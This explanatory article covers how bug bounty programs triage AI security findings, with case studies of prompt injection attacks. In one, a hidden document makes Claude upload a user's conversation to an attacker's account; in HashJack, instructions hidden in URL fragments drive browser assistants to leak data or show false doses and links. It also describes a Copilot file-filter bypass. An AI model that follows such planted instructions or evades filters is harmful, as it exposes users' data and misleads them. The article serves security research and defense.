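# How bug bounty programs triage AI findings that do not reproduce every time

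## How a bounty report is judged, and why AI findings fit the process badly

A bug bounty is an organization's standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws in its products. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023) traces the practice to the early browser maker Netscape in 1995. Google, Apple and the US Department of Defense now run bounties too. More recently, companies have extended bounties to their AI products, such as chatbots, coding tools and assistants that read a user's email. An AI finding is a flaw that someone reports in one of these products. Many AI products are nondeterministic, meaning that they can give different outputs for the same input, but bounty programs developed around software that behaves the same way on every run.

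A researcher finds a flaw and reports it to a bug bounty program, which is an organization's offer to pay for reports of flaws under set rules. The main rule is the scope, which defines the products researchers may test and the kinds of flaw that earn money. Many organizations run their programs through a platform, a company such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd that hosts programs and often does the first review of reports. In that review, called triage, a triager who works for the platform or the program decides whether a report is valid, new, in scope and serious.

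Researchers carry most of the risk, since bounty programs pay only one researcher for each flaw and nothing for a rejected report. Akgul and colleagues asked 159 researchers to rate the difficulties of the work. Slow or missing replies ranked first and disappointing replies second, well ahead of the difficulty of finding bugs. The team recruited mainly among people with public reports from the first half of 2020, so these problems predate the chatbot boom.

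### From submission to payment or closure

A bounty report should give instructions that a stranger can follow. Salesforce, for instance, asks for a list of steps to reproduce the flaw, a summary of the business impact and the role of the user who could start the attack.

When a program uses HackerOne's triage service, software reviews the report first, usually within 5 to 15 minutes. It can forward the report to the validation team or leave it for a human intake analyst. If it has enough information and confidence, it can also ask the researcher for more information or close the report. HackerOne says the software checks scope, the program's rules, overlap with earlier submissions and priority. It also tries some familiar types of attack automatically.

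Then a person tries to reproduce the flaw. Intigriti's *Submission states & close reasons*, the guide of another platform, describes the triage team's initial review as reproducing the flaw and checking the scope. If the flaw reproduces, the report moves to the program, whose own engineers check it again. GitLab's *HackerOne Process* tells engineers to trust the platform's validation but verify it, and then to decide whether the report is out of scope, a feature, informative or a duplicate. A valid report gets a severity score, the developers fix the flaw, someone tests the fix, and the program pays according to its own reward table. A finding may therefore have to reproduce on demand for two people at different companies who have not seen it before.

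### What each closing state does to pay and standing

HackerOne gives each researcher a public reputation score, which starts at 100. The point values below come from HackerOne's *Report States* and *Reputation*. Programs usually reject, without a reward, reports that are invalid, out of scope or of negligible impact, according to *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a study of 9,942 public HackerOne reports.

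| Closing state | Meaning | Payment | Reputation on HackerOne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The program accepted the flaw and fixed it | A bounty, if the program pays for that kind of flaw | +7, and a further 10 to 50 with a bounty |
| Informative | The information is valid but calls for no action | Normally none | No change |
| Duplicate | Someone reported the flaw earlier, the program already knew of it, or one fix covers both reports | Normally none | From +2 to −5, depending on the original report |
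| Not Applicable | The report has no valid, reproducible issue and shows no effect on security | None | −5 |
| Won't Fix | The flaw is real but the program accepts the risk | Normally none | HackerOne has no such state and uses Informative |

HackerOne awards the 7 points when the report reaches the "Triaged" state, before any fix, and takes them back if the report later closes as anything but Resolved. A duplicate earns 2 points if the program later resolves the original, and loses 5 if the original was Not Applicable or if the program had already fixed and published it. A report closed as Spam loses 10 points.

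A researcher can correctly report a flaw and still go unpaid if the report is labeled "Won't Fix" or "Informational." Bugcrowd once used "Won't Fix" for reports that were technically true but irrelevant in context, mitigated in the specific case, or an accepted risk. It later renamed the label "Informational" because that was more neutral. Bugcrowd's current list of states puts Informational among the rejected submissions but also marks it as valid. Bugv's *Report Status* still lists "Won't Fix" for reports of minimal impact and acceptable risk.

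Five points can matter because the reputation score controls a researcher's access. HackerOne limits how many reports a researcher can submit after the score drops, and a high score makes a researcher eligible for invitations to private programs. The researchers whom Akgul and colleagues surveyed ranked reputation near the bottom of their reasons for doing the work, but they ranked these invitations fourth among 13 useful features of platforms. The score may also influence later decisions. Zheng and colleagues compared pairs of similar reports that had ended differently and found that the researcher with the higher reputation tended to get the better outcome. This is only a correlation within public reports, but it suggests a disadvantage for anyone with a few early rejections.

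None of the states in the table is reserved for reports that the triager could not reproduce. Bugcrowd has such a state, Not Reproducible, and counts those reports as invalid. On HackerOne, the triager can ask for more information, and if the researcher doesn't answer within 30 days, the report closes as Informative with no loss of points. The triager can also choose Informative straight away; Zheng and colleagues list "unreproducible problems" among the reasons for that state. If the triager chooses Not Applicable instead, the researcher loses five points for the same failed attempt. Informative also covers out-of-scope reports, intended behavior and accepted risk, so a researcher who gets that label without a comment cannot tell which objection to answer.

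### Four assumptions, and two flaws to try them on

Prompt injections and jailbreaks recur in disputes over triage. Prompt injection is text that makes an AI system follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in content the system reads, such as an email, so the victim, usually the user, never types or sees the attack. Check Point Research (2026) attributes this weakness to the fact that models cannot always separate data from instructions. A jailbreak is a prompt a user writes that gets a model to produce content its developer meant it to refuse, which makes the user the attacker.

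Ordinary triage rests on four assumptions: the same steps give the same result, the product has a specified correct behavior, one bug has one cause, and someone can verify a fix. Consider a website that checks a visitor's password but not the account number that travels with it, so that anyone who changes the number lands in another person's account. Next to this login flaw, put an assistant that reads and sends email. An attacker mails the victim a message with buried instructions, and in three trials out of ten the assistant forwards private mail to the attacker. (A trial is one complete run from a fresh, stated starting condition.)

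The steps for the login flaw work every time a triager follows them, so the flaw fits HackerOne's definition of a triaged report, a "live and reproducible vulnerability". The email attack works only sometimes because a model's output is typically partly random, and a triager who tries it once has a 70% chance of seeing nothing happen. The triager could then defensibly close the report as Not Applicable under the wording of the closing states, even though the flaw is real.

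A login page is clearly supposed to keep strangers out. An email assistant is harder to judge because it is supposed to read messages, act on requests and forward mail, and an attack uses those same actions in the wrong circumstances. Williams makes the general point in *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security* that AI features "create behaviors that do not follow fixed paths". The triager has to decide whether the product failed or did its job, and "intended behavior" is already among the rejection reasons that Zheng and colleagues collected from ordinary software. In the email case, the triager can at least point to the fact that private mail reached a stranger, but many jailbreaks offer nothing comparable.

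The third assumption matters for duplicates. HackerOne lets a program close a report as a duplicate when a single fix resolves several submissions with one underlying issue. Two researchers who report the login flaw have plainly found the same issue, a missing check in one place. Now suppose a second researcher hides instructions in a calendar invitation and gets the assistant to delete files. Both attacks have the same cause in the model, its weak separation of data from instructions, but in the product they involve different inputs and permissions, and the developers could block either one without touching the other. Conventional software has a milder version of this problem. Under HackerOne's standard for it, updated in January 2026, a program that receives several reports of the same class of flaw in similar parts of a product should pay for the value each report adds, not simply for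 the number of reports.

After the website's developers add the missing check, someone repeats the request and the site refuses it. HackerOne can then mark the report Resolved, which means "no longer reproducible". Bugcrowd's *Assigning Submission Statuses* similarly bars a program from closing a new report as a duplicate of a resolved one, since a flaw that still reproduces is a sign that the fix failed. A fix to the email assistant is harder to confirm. Suppose its developers add a filter and a tester runs the attack three times without success. If the attack used to work three times in ten, three failures in a row would happen about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34) even if the filter did nothing. Even if the filter does block that message, a reworded one might still work.

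Conventional software can break the first assumption too. A race condition, a flaw that appears only when two operations overlap, may take many attempts to trigger. But engineers can usually agree on the correct behavior, point to the cause in the code, and check a colleague's fix by reading it. The email attack makes all four assumptions doubtful at once.

### AI findings and AI-written reports

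An AI finding is about an AI product, whether a person or a tool discovered it. An AI-written report is drafted or generated by an AI tool and can be about any kind of software. One report can be both, but most of the public argument about "AI bug reports" is about AI-written ones. In a webinar summarized in HackerOne's *3 Signals You Can't Ignore from the 2025 Hacker-Powered Security Report*, Jewel Timpe, the company's director of triage, distinguished the reports people submit on AI products from the AI-generated reports the triage team also sees.

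Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) describes AI as a research tool, not as the product being tested. Wordfence runs a bounty for flaws in WordPress, the website software. Between late November 2025 and spring 2026, the share of reports whose submitters said they had used AI rose from 16% to about 66%, but the products under test were still WordPress software. Most of the work of "hackbots", autonomous programs that hunt for flaws, also uses AI to test products that are not themselves AI. Williams counts more than 1,100 hackbot submissions to HackerOne in the period covered by its 2025 report. Nearly half were valid, and 78% of the valid ones were cross-site scripting, a decades-old type of web flaw.

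News coverage often conflates reports about AI vulnerabilities with reports written by AI. Space Security Sentinel's *HackerOne Exec Explains Key Security Trends in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a rise in reports "either related to or generated by AI tools" and then cites HackerOne's 210% figure, which covers only reports about AI. The headline of Knowles (2025), *AI vulnerability reports surge as hackbots reshape cyber risks*, invites the same reading. The confusion matters in practice because the two kinds of report call for opposite approaches to triage. The large volume of machine-written submissions, which Elastic saw grow in the first half of 2026, is a reason to close weak reports quickly, but a triager has to keep retesting an AI vulnerability that reproduces only three times in ten.

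### How fast AI findings are growing

HackerOne (2025) announced that valid AI vulnerability reports on its platform had risen 210% in a year, and valid reports of prompt injection 540%. That year ran from July 2024 to June 2025 (HackerOne, *Hacker-Powered Security Report*, 2025). About 65% of the increase in AI reports came from security problems such as prompt injection, and 35% from problems HackerOne classes as AI safety, such as misuse or unreliable output.

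These counts come from the platform itself, which sells AI testing, and include only reports that survived triage. The rise could reflect more flaws, more programs that accept AI findings, or more people looking. The share of surveyed researchers who focus on AI did rise, from 9% to 19%. Knowles puts bounties for AI flaws at more than $2.1 million, still under 3% of the $81 million that HackerOne's programs paid in total. Those AI bounties grew 339%, faster than the number of valid AI reports, so the average payment per valid AI report rose by roughly 40%.

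For the following year, July 2025 to June 2026, HackerOne (2026) gives growth over two years instead of one. Valid AI reports rose 222% over the two years, and leaks of system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to a model) rose 557%. Compared with the earlier figure, growth in valid reports appears to have almost stopped suddenly. If the first year had 100 valid reports, the second had 310 and the third 322, a rise of only 4%.

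That inference is probably unsafe, because the two editions seem to count differently. In 2025 HackerOne reported 1,121 programs with AI in scope, up 270% in one year, which implies about 300 the year before. In November 2026 its chief executive, Kara Sprague, told Zorz (2026), in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, that the number had doubled in two years. Doubling 300 gives 600, little more than half of the 1,121 already reported. Part of the gap may come from the 2025 definition, which also included programs that had only received a valid AI report. HackerOne also changed some of its categories of AI flaw between the editions. Valid AI reports have roughly tripled since 2024 on either count, but the growth rate in the latest year is unknown.

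## Choosing the channel and showing harm: reports closed as out of scope or intended behavior

A program can reject an AI finding without disputing that it works. The triager may decide that the finding belongs in another channel ("out of scope") or that the product behaved as designed ("intended behavior"). Researchers can prevent some of these closures by reading the exclusions closely and stating at the top of the report who is harmed and how. Better writing won't prevent closures that follow from rules the vendor intends to keep.

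### Before filing

Scope rules for AI products tend to separate a model's output from what an attacker can do with the model. Anthropic's policy text of May 7, 2026 limits its bug bounty to "vulnerabilities in our infrastructure and code" and excludes issues with "model content and responses", such as jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (made-up false statements). Researchers can email those to a separate address. Google opened a rewards program for its AI products in October 2025 and directs content complaints to the products' feedback buttons, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. OpenAI runs separate programs for safety and security.

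Some exclusions depend on who is affected. Microsoft typically pays nothing for prompt injection that has no security impact on anyone except the attacker. In a 2023 scope table, Google ruled out jailbreaks in the researcher's own session but accepted injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account.

The reward categories in Google's newer program are based on effects, such as stolen data or a changed account. A researcher who titles a report "Prompt injection in Gemini" has named the technique but not the effect that Google pays for. This distinction mostly explains why press accounts of the program seem to conflict. SecurityWeek reported that prompt injections were out of scope, while TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* listed them among the eligible flaws.

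A large company may also have several channels for what looks like one product. Google has separate programs for Chrome, AI products and abuse, and a flaw in Chrome's Gemini assistant could concern either the browser or the Google service behind it. Under Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ*, a leaked system prompt is not a Chrome bug, though it may qualify under another Google program.

After choosing a channel, the researcher should name the attacker, the victim, the security boundary and the harm. A security boundary is a limit on who may read, change or trigger something, which the product is supposed to enforce. For the email assistant that forwarded private mail, the statement would be:

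- Attacker: anyone who can send the victim an email.
- Victim: the owner of the account, who only asked for a summary of the inbox.
- Boundary: only the owner may decide who receives mail from the account.
- Harm: a private message arrived at an outside address that the researcher controls.

Filling in these lines often shows how the program is likely to rule. If the attacker and the victim are the same person, the finding is probably a jailbreak and belongs in the content channel. If the researcher cannot name a boundary, the program will probably close the report as intended behavior.

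If the same report opens with a screenshot of the assistant saying it ignored its instructions and forwarded the mail, the first thing the triager sees is a model response, which the policy excludes. The screenshot is also weak evidence, because a model can describe an action it never took. Microsoft's list of exclusions covers a model that merely "pretends to run arbitrary code". Evidence from outside the conversation, such as the forwarded message in the researcher's second mailbox, a request in a server log, or a changed setting, avoids both problems.

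The researcher needs to show the harm in the exact product under test, because an injection can do only what the product's permissions allow. Participants in a discussion at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered an AI feature that summarizes web pages, where a page could plant instructions for the model. One participant suggested running the feature outside the user's logged-in session, so that an injection could neither leak the user's data nor act on the user's behalf. Another thought this would leave mostly a "vandalization/pranking issue". Someone replied that more was possible, since some testing had already got the models to access external sites.

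### A data theft that Anthropic's program classed as model safety

In October 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that a document could make Claude, Anthropic's assistant, send a user's private data to a stranger. He describes the attack in *Claude Pirate*, published on Embrace The Red.

Claude can write and run code in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that Anthropic had recently given network access. The default setting, "Package managers only", allowed connections to a short list of addresses, mainly services that supply software components. The list also included Anthropic's own API, through which other programs use Claude, and an attacker can have an account there too.

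In the demonstration, a user asked Claude to summarize a document that contained hidden instructions. Claude copied the user's most recent conversation into a file and uploaded it to Anthropic's file storage under the attacker's access key. The file then appeared in the attacker's account. A single upload could carry up to 30 megabytes.

Every line of the statement can be filled in for this case. The attacker wrote the document, and the victim asked for a summary of it. The boundary was the separation between two customers' accounts, and the harm was that a private conversation ended up in the wrong account. Rehberger filed the report through HackerOne on October 25. An hour later the program closed it as "explicitly out of scope", explaining that it was a model safety issue.

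Rehberger then published the finding, and Anthropic later told him that data theft of this kind was in scope. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* also reported this. In his October 30 update, Rehberger attributed the closure to a "process hiccup" that Anthropic would work on.

The attack was unreliable at first. It worked on Rehberger's first attempt, but Claude then refused the instructions for some time until he reworked them. Failed reproduction probably played no part in the decision to close the report, because the program gave a reason that would apply equally to an attack that worked every time.

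The 2026 policy text, which may differ from the wording in force that October, shows how a triager could misclassify this attack. The theft begins with a model response, in which Claude follows text it should have treated as data, so a triager who classifies the attack by that step will file it under model safety. But the attack ends with a file in another customer's account, and none of Anthropic's examples of excluded content involves moving data between customers. Rehberger also proposed a fix outside the model, which was to let the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account. This would block the upload even if Claude followed every hidden instruction, so the flaw was in "infrastructure and code" by the program's own definition. Six months after the reversal, the policy text still did not mention prompt injection, so each triager has to work this out again.

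A better objection for Anthropic would have been that the risk was already known and accepted. Its documentation warned that someone could trick Claude into sending information to third parties, and it advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. Rehberger argued that users could take the "Package managers only" setting to be safe. This is a strong reply, because users have reason to expect a product to enforce a limit that its settings describe. The documentation also told users to report issues with the thumbs-down button, the sort of channel companies use for bad answers, which would not have helped anyone separate those from security flaws.

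Rehberger summed up the dispute this way: "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." This distinction fits the Claude case but is a poor general rule for sorting reports, because programs exclude jailbreaks even though the people who write them are adversaries too. The Claude finding differs from a jailbreak because the attack harmed someone other than the attacker.

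### HashJack: one technique and three rulings

The security company Cato Networks tested the same technique on several browser assistants in the summer of 2025, and the vendors disagreed about whether it was a vulnerability. *HashJack* (Simonovich, 2025) describes instructions placed after the # sign in a web address. Browsers use that part, called the fragment, on the user's machine and do not send it to the website, but some AI browsers passed the whole address to their assistant. If a victim followed a link to a real bank's site and asked the assistant an ordinary question, the assistant would read the attacker's text along with the page.

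Simonovich tried six scenarios: fake support numbers, data theft, false financial news, instructions for installing malware, altered medicine doses, and fake login links. The results varied by product.

| Product | What the attack achieved | Rulings and severity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet (Perplexity) | False text, working links, and background requests that carried the user's data to the attacker | Bugcrowd: Not Applicable on August 19, reopened August 21, P1 (critical) on October 10 | Final fix on November 18 |
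| Copilot in Edge (Microsoft) | False text and links, with a confirmation dialog before a link opened | Microsoft confirmed the issue on September 12; no severity given | Fix reported on October 27 |
| Gemini in Chrome (Google) | False text and links, which Chrome often rewrote as Google searches | Chrome program: S3 (low) for links that skipped the rewriting, and the technique itself not a vulnerability. Abuse program: "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", S4, on October 3 | Unresolved on November 25 |

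Google's case shows most clearly that a program can reproduce a finding and still not accept it. Simonovich reported HashJack to the Chrome program on August 23, and an engineer reproduced it two days later. By August 27 the program had accepted only a side issue, the links that Chrome failed to turn into searches. Google directed Gemini-related issues to its abuse program, so Simonovich filed a separate report there on October 1. That program closed it two days later.

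Simonovich described Google's reasons to Help Net Security in *New “HashJack” attack can hijack AI browsers and assistants*. He said Google does not treat control of a model's output as a vulnerability, even when the output contains harmful instructions. Google regarded the effect as "social engineering", meaning that the attacker deceives a person without breaking a security boundary.

This account of Google's position comes from the researcher, but Chromium's published rules are consistent with it. Under the rules on URL fragments, an assistant may use web addresses when it writes an answer, and controlling the answer is not a security issue "unless some further harm to a user can be demonstrated". Links that leak information when a user follows them do not qualify as security issues either, because ordinary web pages can already supply such links. An injection that makes the assistant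 take an unintended action or leak information may qualify.

Simonovich probably could not have read those rules before filing. Windows Report's *Google Quietly Sets New AI Security Rules in Chrome* found that an archived copy of the page from late August had no section on AI. When Google launched its AI program that October, its managers acknowledged that the scope of AI rewards "wasn't always clear", TechRadar reported. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* lists clearer scope and reward amounts as a benefit of moving AI findings out of the abuse program.

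Perplexity's higher severity rating has a factual basis. Comet is agentic, meaning it can take actions such as filling in forms and clicking buttons. In Simonovich's test, a user on a demonstration bank page asked about a loan, and Comet sent account details to the attacker in the background. Neither Copilot nor Gemini did this. Google's rules would arguably have covered the Comet result, because private information left the browser without the user's approval.

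The disagreement between Microsoft and Google is harder to explain by what the products did. Both assistants displayed the attacker's text, and both put an obstacle between the user and the attacker's link. Microsoft said it had fully resolved its case and looked for similar variants, while Google left the behavior in place. Microsoft's fix suggests that the two companies set different thresholds for acting on nearly the same evidence. Microsoft still may not have considered HashJack a serious vulnerability, since Simonovich lists no payment or severity from the company.

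Simonovich first wrote to Perplexity about the Comet finding on July 30, could not reach anyone, and opened a case on Bugcrowd two weeks later. Bugcrowd closed it as Not Applicable because the triager could not see a security impact. Simonovich supplied more scenarios, and within two days Bugcrowd had reopened the case and marked it reproducible. The technique had not changed, so this is good evidence that spelling out the harm helps. But the case then sat for 50 days without action, until Perplexity acknowledged that it had mishandled the report and the rating became P1.

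Cato sells products that it says reduce the effects of HashJack, so it has a reason to stress the danger. Simonovich conceded to Help Net Security that widespread exploitation was unlikely, because the victim has to open the link and then ask the assistant a question. The attack failed against OpenAI's Atlas browser and Claude for Chrome. Simonovich explained that Claude for Chrome had no direct access to the fragment.

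### Four Copilot reports that Microsoft rejected

In early January 2026 the engineer John Russell made public what he counted as four vulnerabilities in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. TecnetOne, a technology company that reviewed the dispute, lists direct and indirect prompt injection that exposed the system prompt, a way around the limits on file uploads, and command execution inside Copilot's isolated Linux environment. Microsoft closed the cases, saying they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", according to HackingPassion's *Microsoft Patches Copilot Vulnerability That Leaked Data with One Click* (2026).

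Microsoft judged the reports against its bug bar, the public criteria it uses to decide what counts as a vulnerability. According to TecnetOne, Microsoft found that the behavior crossed no defined security boundary, the effects stayed within the user's own session, and nobody gained unauthorized data or privileges. The reports therefore had no victim to name in the four-part statement.

The upload finding drew the most attention. Copilot refuses certain file types, and Russell got around this by encoding a refused file as plain text and having Copilot rebuild it. This bypasses the filter, but whether it crosses a security boundary depends on what the filter protects. The bypass would matter if a forbidden file could harm the service or another customer, but a user who analyzes a file in a private session harms nobody.

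A sandbox is meant to let code run without reaching anything important, so running commands inside one is not an escape. Eye Security, a security firm, got Copilot to execute commands in its sandbox and package files for download. For a finding like this, the researcher has to show what became reachable, such as another customer's data or the machine that hosts the sandbox.

Other researchers disagreed with Russell about what the findings meant. Some saw only the known weakness of language models that makes prompt injection possible. Another pointed to a similar case in which hidden text in a Word document made Copilot behave erratically and crash. According to TecnetOne, the security project OWASP says a leaked system prompt is not a vulnerability by itself but becomes a risk if the prompt contains sensitive data or the product relies on it to enforce security rules.

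Russell's best reply was that Claude refused the same inputs, which makes it hard for Microsoft to say that every language model must accept them. The comparison shows that Microsoft had a choice about its filters, but it does not identify a victim, which the report still lacked. A stricter product may be better designed, but that does not mean the looser one has a vulnerability.

Microsoft's decisions on other Copilot findings suggest that it was applying a rule rather than dismissing all prompt injection. On January 13, 2026, about a week after Russell's disclosure, it fixed Reprompt, a flaw that let an attacker take personal data from Copilot after the victim clicked one link. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the attacker could ask Copilot where the user lived or which files the user had opened that day. Unlike Russell's reports, as described, Reprompt put another person's data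 at stake. The Alliance also reported that Microsoft later rated SearchLeak critical, its highest severity. SearchLeak was a flaw in the business version of Copilot that also started with a prompt inside a link.

### One researcher's account of a Gemini closure

*Training Data Vomit* (June 2026), a Hugging Face community article, gives only the researcher's side of a dispute with Google. The researcher says that an extremely long, repetitive request made Gemini in Google Search print text from its training data, including real people's names and email addresses. The researcher sent Google more than ten reports, which Google closed as "Intended Behavior". According to the researcher, the triager saw no clear attack scenario and warned that taking the matter outside official channels could lead to a ban.

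The article needs cautious reading. It includes a timeline that the author labels as satire, and the author used Gemini to help analyze and structure parts of the text. The author also wrongly argues that the output must have been memorized because a model could not have invented working program code. Writing new working code is one of the most common uses of these models. To show memorization, the researcher would have to match the output to an original document.

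The author also argues that the behavior's later disappearance proves it was a vulnerability: "The patch defines the bug." Google may have fixed the problem because of the reports, but companies also fix many faults that have nothing to do with security. Google may also have changed a length limit or updated the model for other reasons. The article describes the change as an emergency fix that followed almost immediately, but also says that performance stabilized incrementally.

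Google could still have been wrong to close the reports. Its 2023 scope table accepted the extraction of training data that leaked sensitive, non-public information, and excluded the extraction of public or harmless text. The ruling should depend on whether the names and addresses belonged to real people and came from a private source. The closed ticket's title, "State Transition Vulnerability and Resource Exhaustion via Structural Complexity", mentions neither those people nor their data. The tracker probably just kept the title that the researcher had typed, although the author reads its pairing with the status "Intended Behavior" as Google's admission that the technical claim was true. If the report had opened with one verified private record and identified the person it belonged to, Google would have had to decide whether private data had leaked.

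### The vendors' case for excluding model output

Vendors have a reasonable argument for excluding most bad output from their bounties. If a user gets a model to write something offensive and then reads it, nobody has gained access to anything. Chromium says the guardrails meant to keep answers from Chrome's AI features safe and reasonable "do not form a security boundary". Google's 2023 table also excluded harmful answers already available online.

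Jailbreaks are also difficult for bounty programs because people can reword a request endlessly. A program that paid for each successful wording could keep paying for the same weakness for as long as the model had it. Google told researchers it did not consider a rewards program "the right format" for content issues. SecurityWeek notes that reports on content should record the model, the context and other metadata.

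Google's design for the agent in Chrome takes this reasoning further. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) calls the main model "inherently vulnerable" to indirect prompt injection because it reads untrusted pages. Google therefore built defenses around the model. A separate model checks each proposed action against the user's goal without seeing the raw web content, other controls restrict which sites the agent can read or act on, and the agent is meant to ask before making a purchase or sending a message. Because developers already assume that injections can influence the model, they learn little from a report that one did, but a report that the agent got past one of the limits shows them that a defense failed. Google offers up to $20,000 for serious cases of this kind. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* similarly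 prioritizes preventing attackers from running arbitrary code and preventing the disclosure of user information from one site to another.

This argument justifies limiting what a bounty pays for, but the excluded behavior can still be harmful. In one HashJack test, all three assistants displayed a false medicine dose beside a page about the drug, and a person who believed it could be badly hurt. Google surely does not intend Gemini to give false doses, so "intended behavior" is a poor label for that closure. "Harmful, but outside this program" would be more accurate and would make it clear to the researcher that the disagreement is about scope.

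### Telling a correct closure from a misrouted one

When a report is misrouted, the exclusion cited usually doesn't match the attack's final effect. Anthropic's program cited model safety as the exclusion for an attack that ended with a file in a stranger's account. By contrast, Microsoft said that Russell's findings stayed within the user's own session, which matched the findings as described. Researchers should compare the closing comment with the attack's final effect rather than its first step, because almost every prompt injection starts the same way, with a model misreading some text.

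Another useful test is whether the same result would be a security flaw if ordinary software had caused it. A bug that copied private conversations into another customer's account plainly would be, while a web page that displayed a false news story would not. The Chromium project applies this reasoning to links, and in many cases it is enough to decide whether a finding is a security flaw.

HashJack in Gemini is a harder case. An attacker cannot normally place text beside a bank's page without finding a flaw in the bank's site, so the assistant gave the attacker a new ability. Chromium's rules for deceptive displays accept a report if the researcher makes a convincing case that the display would lead a user into a wrong security decision. A fake login link in the browser's assistant, next to a real bank page, comes close to that standard. But the same rules exclude a deception that only gets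 a user to open an unexpected link, unless the researcher shows security consequences, and Chrome often turned the link into a search. Simonovich had a fair argument, but the rules also supported Google's answer, so this looks like a real disagreement about where the boundary lies rather than a clerical error.

Researchers sometimes point out that the vendor could fix the problem in code. This is useful evidence against a "model safety" label, as Rehberger's proposed sandbox restriction shows, but it does not show harm. Google could stop passing URL fragments to Gemini and still maintain that HashJack did not cross a security boundary.

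When a program closes a report and sends the researcher to another program, it has not yet ruled on the merits. Simonovich was right to file again when Google pointed to the abuse program, and the answer on October 3 was the actual ruling. If the reason for a closure does not match the attack, the researcher can reply briefly by quoting the exclusion, identifying the event outside the conversation, and naming the person who lost something. Repeating the model's most alarming answer will only make the report look more like a complaint about content.

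A correctly closed finding may still become valid when the product changes. Gemini in Chrome could only display text and links when Simonovich tested it in August 2025. By December, Google was preparing to let it click and type on websites, the kind of ability that made HashJack a critical flaw in Comet. A researcher whose text-only injection was rejected should test it again after a release that adds such abilities, and file a new report if the injection now makes the assistant act or leak data.

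## Measuring how often a finding works

Once a report names a victim and a harm, the triager has to see the attack work. In the earlier example, the attack on the email assistant was assumed to work in three trials out of ten. In practice, a researcher has to estimate the success rate, the share of trials in which the reported effect occurs, by running the attack many times.

### Why the same input can give different outputs

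A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. Each calculation depends on the tokens already picked, so one unlikely pick can redirect the rest of the answer. The email assistant may start one run with "Here is a summary" and go on summarizing, but start another by calling its forwarding tool.

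The temperature setting controls how strongly the random pick favors likely tokens. Answers to the same prompt can differ even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports a test in which an open model from the Qwen family received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

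Rounding causes these differences. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1,000 + 4 + 4. Working from left to right, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 after each addition and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. An AI server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. That size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see or control. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a small rounding difference can change which one is ranked higher.

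Thinking Machines Lab then swapped in calculations whose order does not depend on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. This is strong evidence that batching was the cause. The fix slows the server. In a separate speed test, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with it and 26 without. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, open-source software for running models, built the method into their server. A company that runs its own model could give its triagers a repeatable mode, but an outside researcher cannot switch one on. For a typical consumer assistant, the random choice of tokens probably causes more of the variation than rounding does.

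The company may also change the product between two trials. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is dated September 1, and by November 11 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was reviewing the card for the next version in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The HashJack report to Perplexity took about eight weeks to get its final severity rating, so a triager can easily end up testing a different model from the one the researcher measured.

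Changes to filters are harder to track than new model versions, which at least have new names. In Fable 5.1, a classifier (an automated screen for risky requests) can pass a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so two trials under one product name may reach different models. Anthropic now shows the user when this happens. But according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company announced safeguards in 2026 that would alter certain requests, or steer the model's answers, without telling the user. It dropped the plan within 48 hours after a strong public reaction. Those safeguards covered only help with developing advanced AI, so they probably affected few bounty reports, if any. Still, a company can make such changes without leaving anything for a researcher to record.

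The remaining differences come from the assistant's surroundings. Besides the latest request, its input includes earlier messages in the conversation, facts saved from previous chats, the contents of the inbox, and descriptions of the tools it may use. Two people who type the same sentence into two accounts therefore give the model different inputs. Success rates also vary widely by type of product. VentureBeat reported that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a system where the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards.

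| Source of variation | Can an outside researcher hold it fixed? |
|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | Only if the product offers a temperature setting, and then not completely |
| Batching on the server | No |
| Model version | Often, by selecting a named version |
| Filters and fallback models | No, but the researcher can note any visible switch |
| Account, memory, tools and permissions | Yes, with a dedicated test account |
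| Conversation history | Yes, by starting a new conversation |

It is better to test the product as a victim would use it, hold constant whatever the account allows, and run repeated trials to show the effect of what still varies. A researcher with direct access to the model could set the temperature to 0 and test there, but that measures a different system, without the product's filters, tools and instructions.

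### Running the trials

Before the first trial, the researcher should write down what will count as a success. Like the evidence of harm, the definition should rest on an event outside the conversation. For the email assistant, the plan might read:

- Success: the private test message arrives at the outside address within five minutes.
- Failure: anything else, including a refusal, a warning, or a summary that ignores the attacker's email.
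- Void trial: the service returns an error before the assistant opens the inbox. The researcher repeats the trial and reports how often this happened.
- Starting condition: a new conversation, memory switched off, and the same ten messages in the inbox.
- Number of trials: 50.

The line about void trials prevents a common kind of self-deception. A researcher who decides only afterwards which failures were glitches will tend to exclude the runs that hurt the report.

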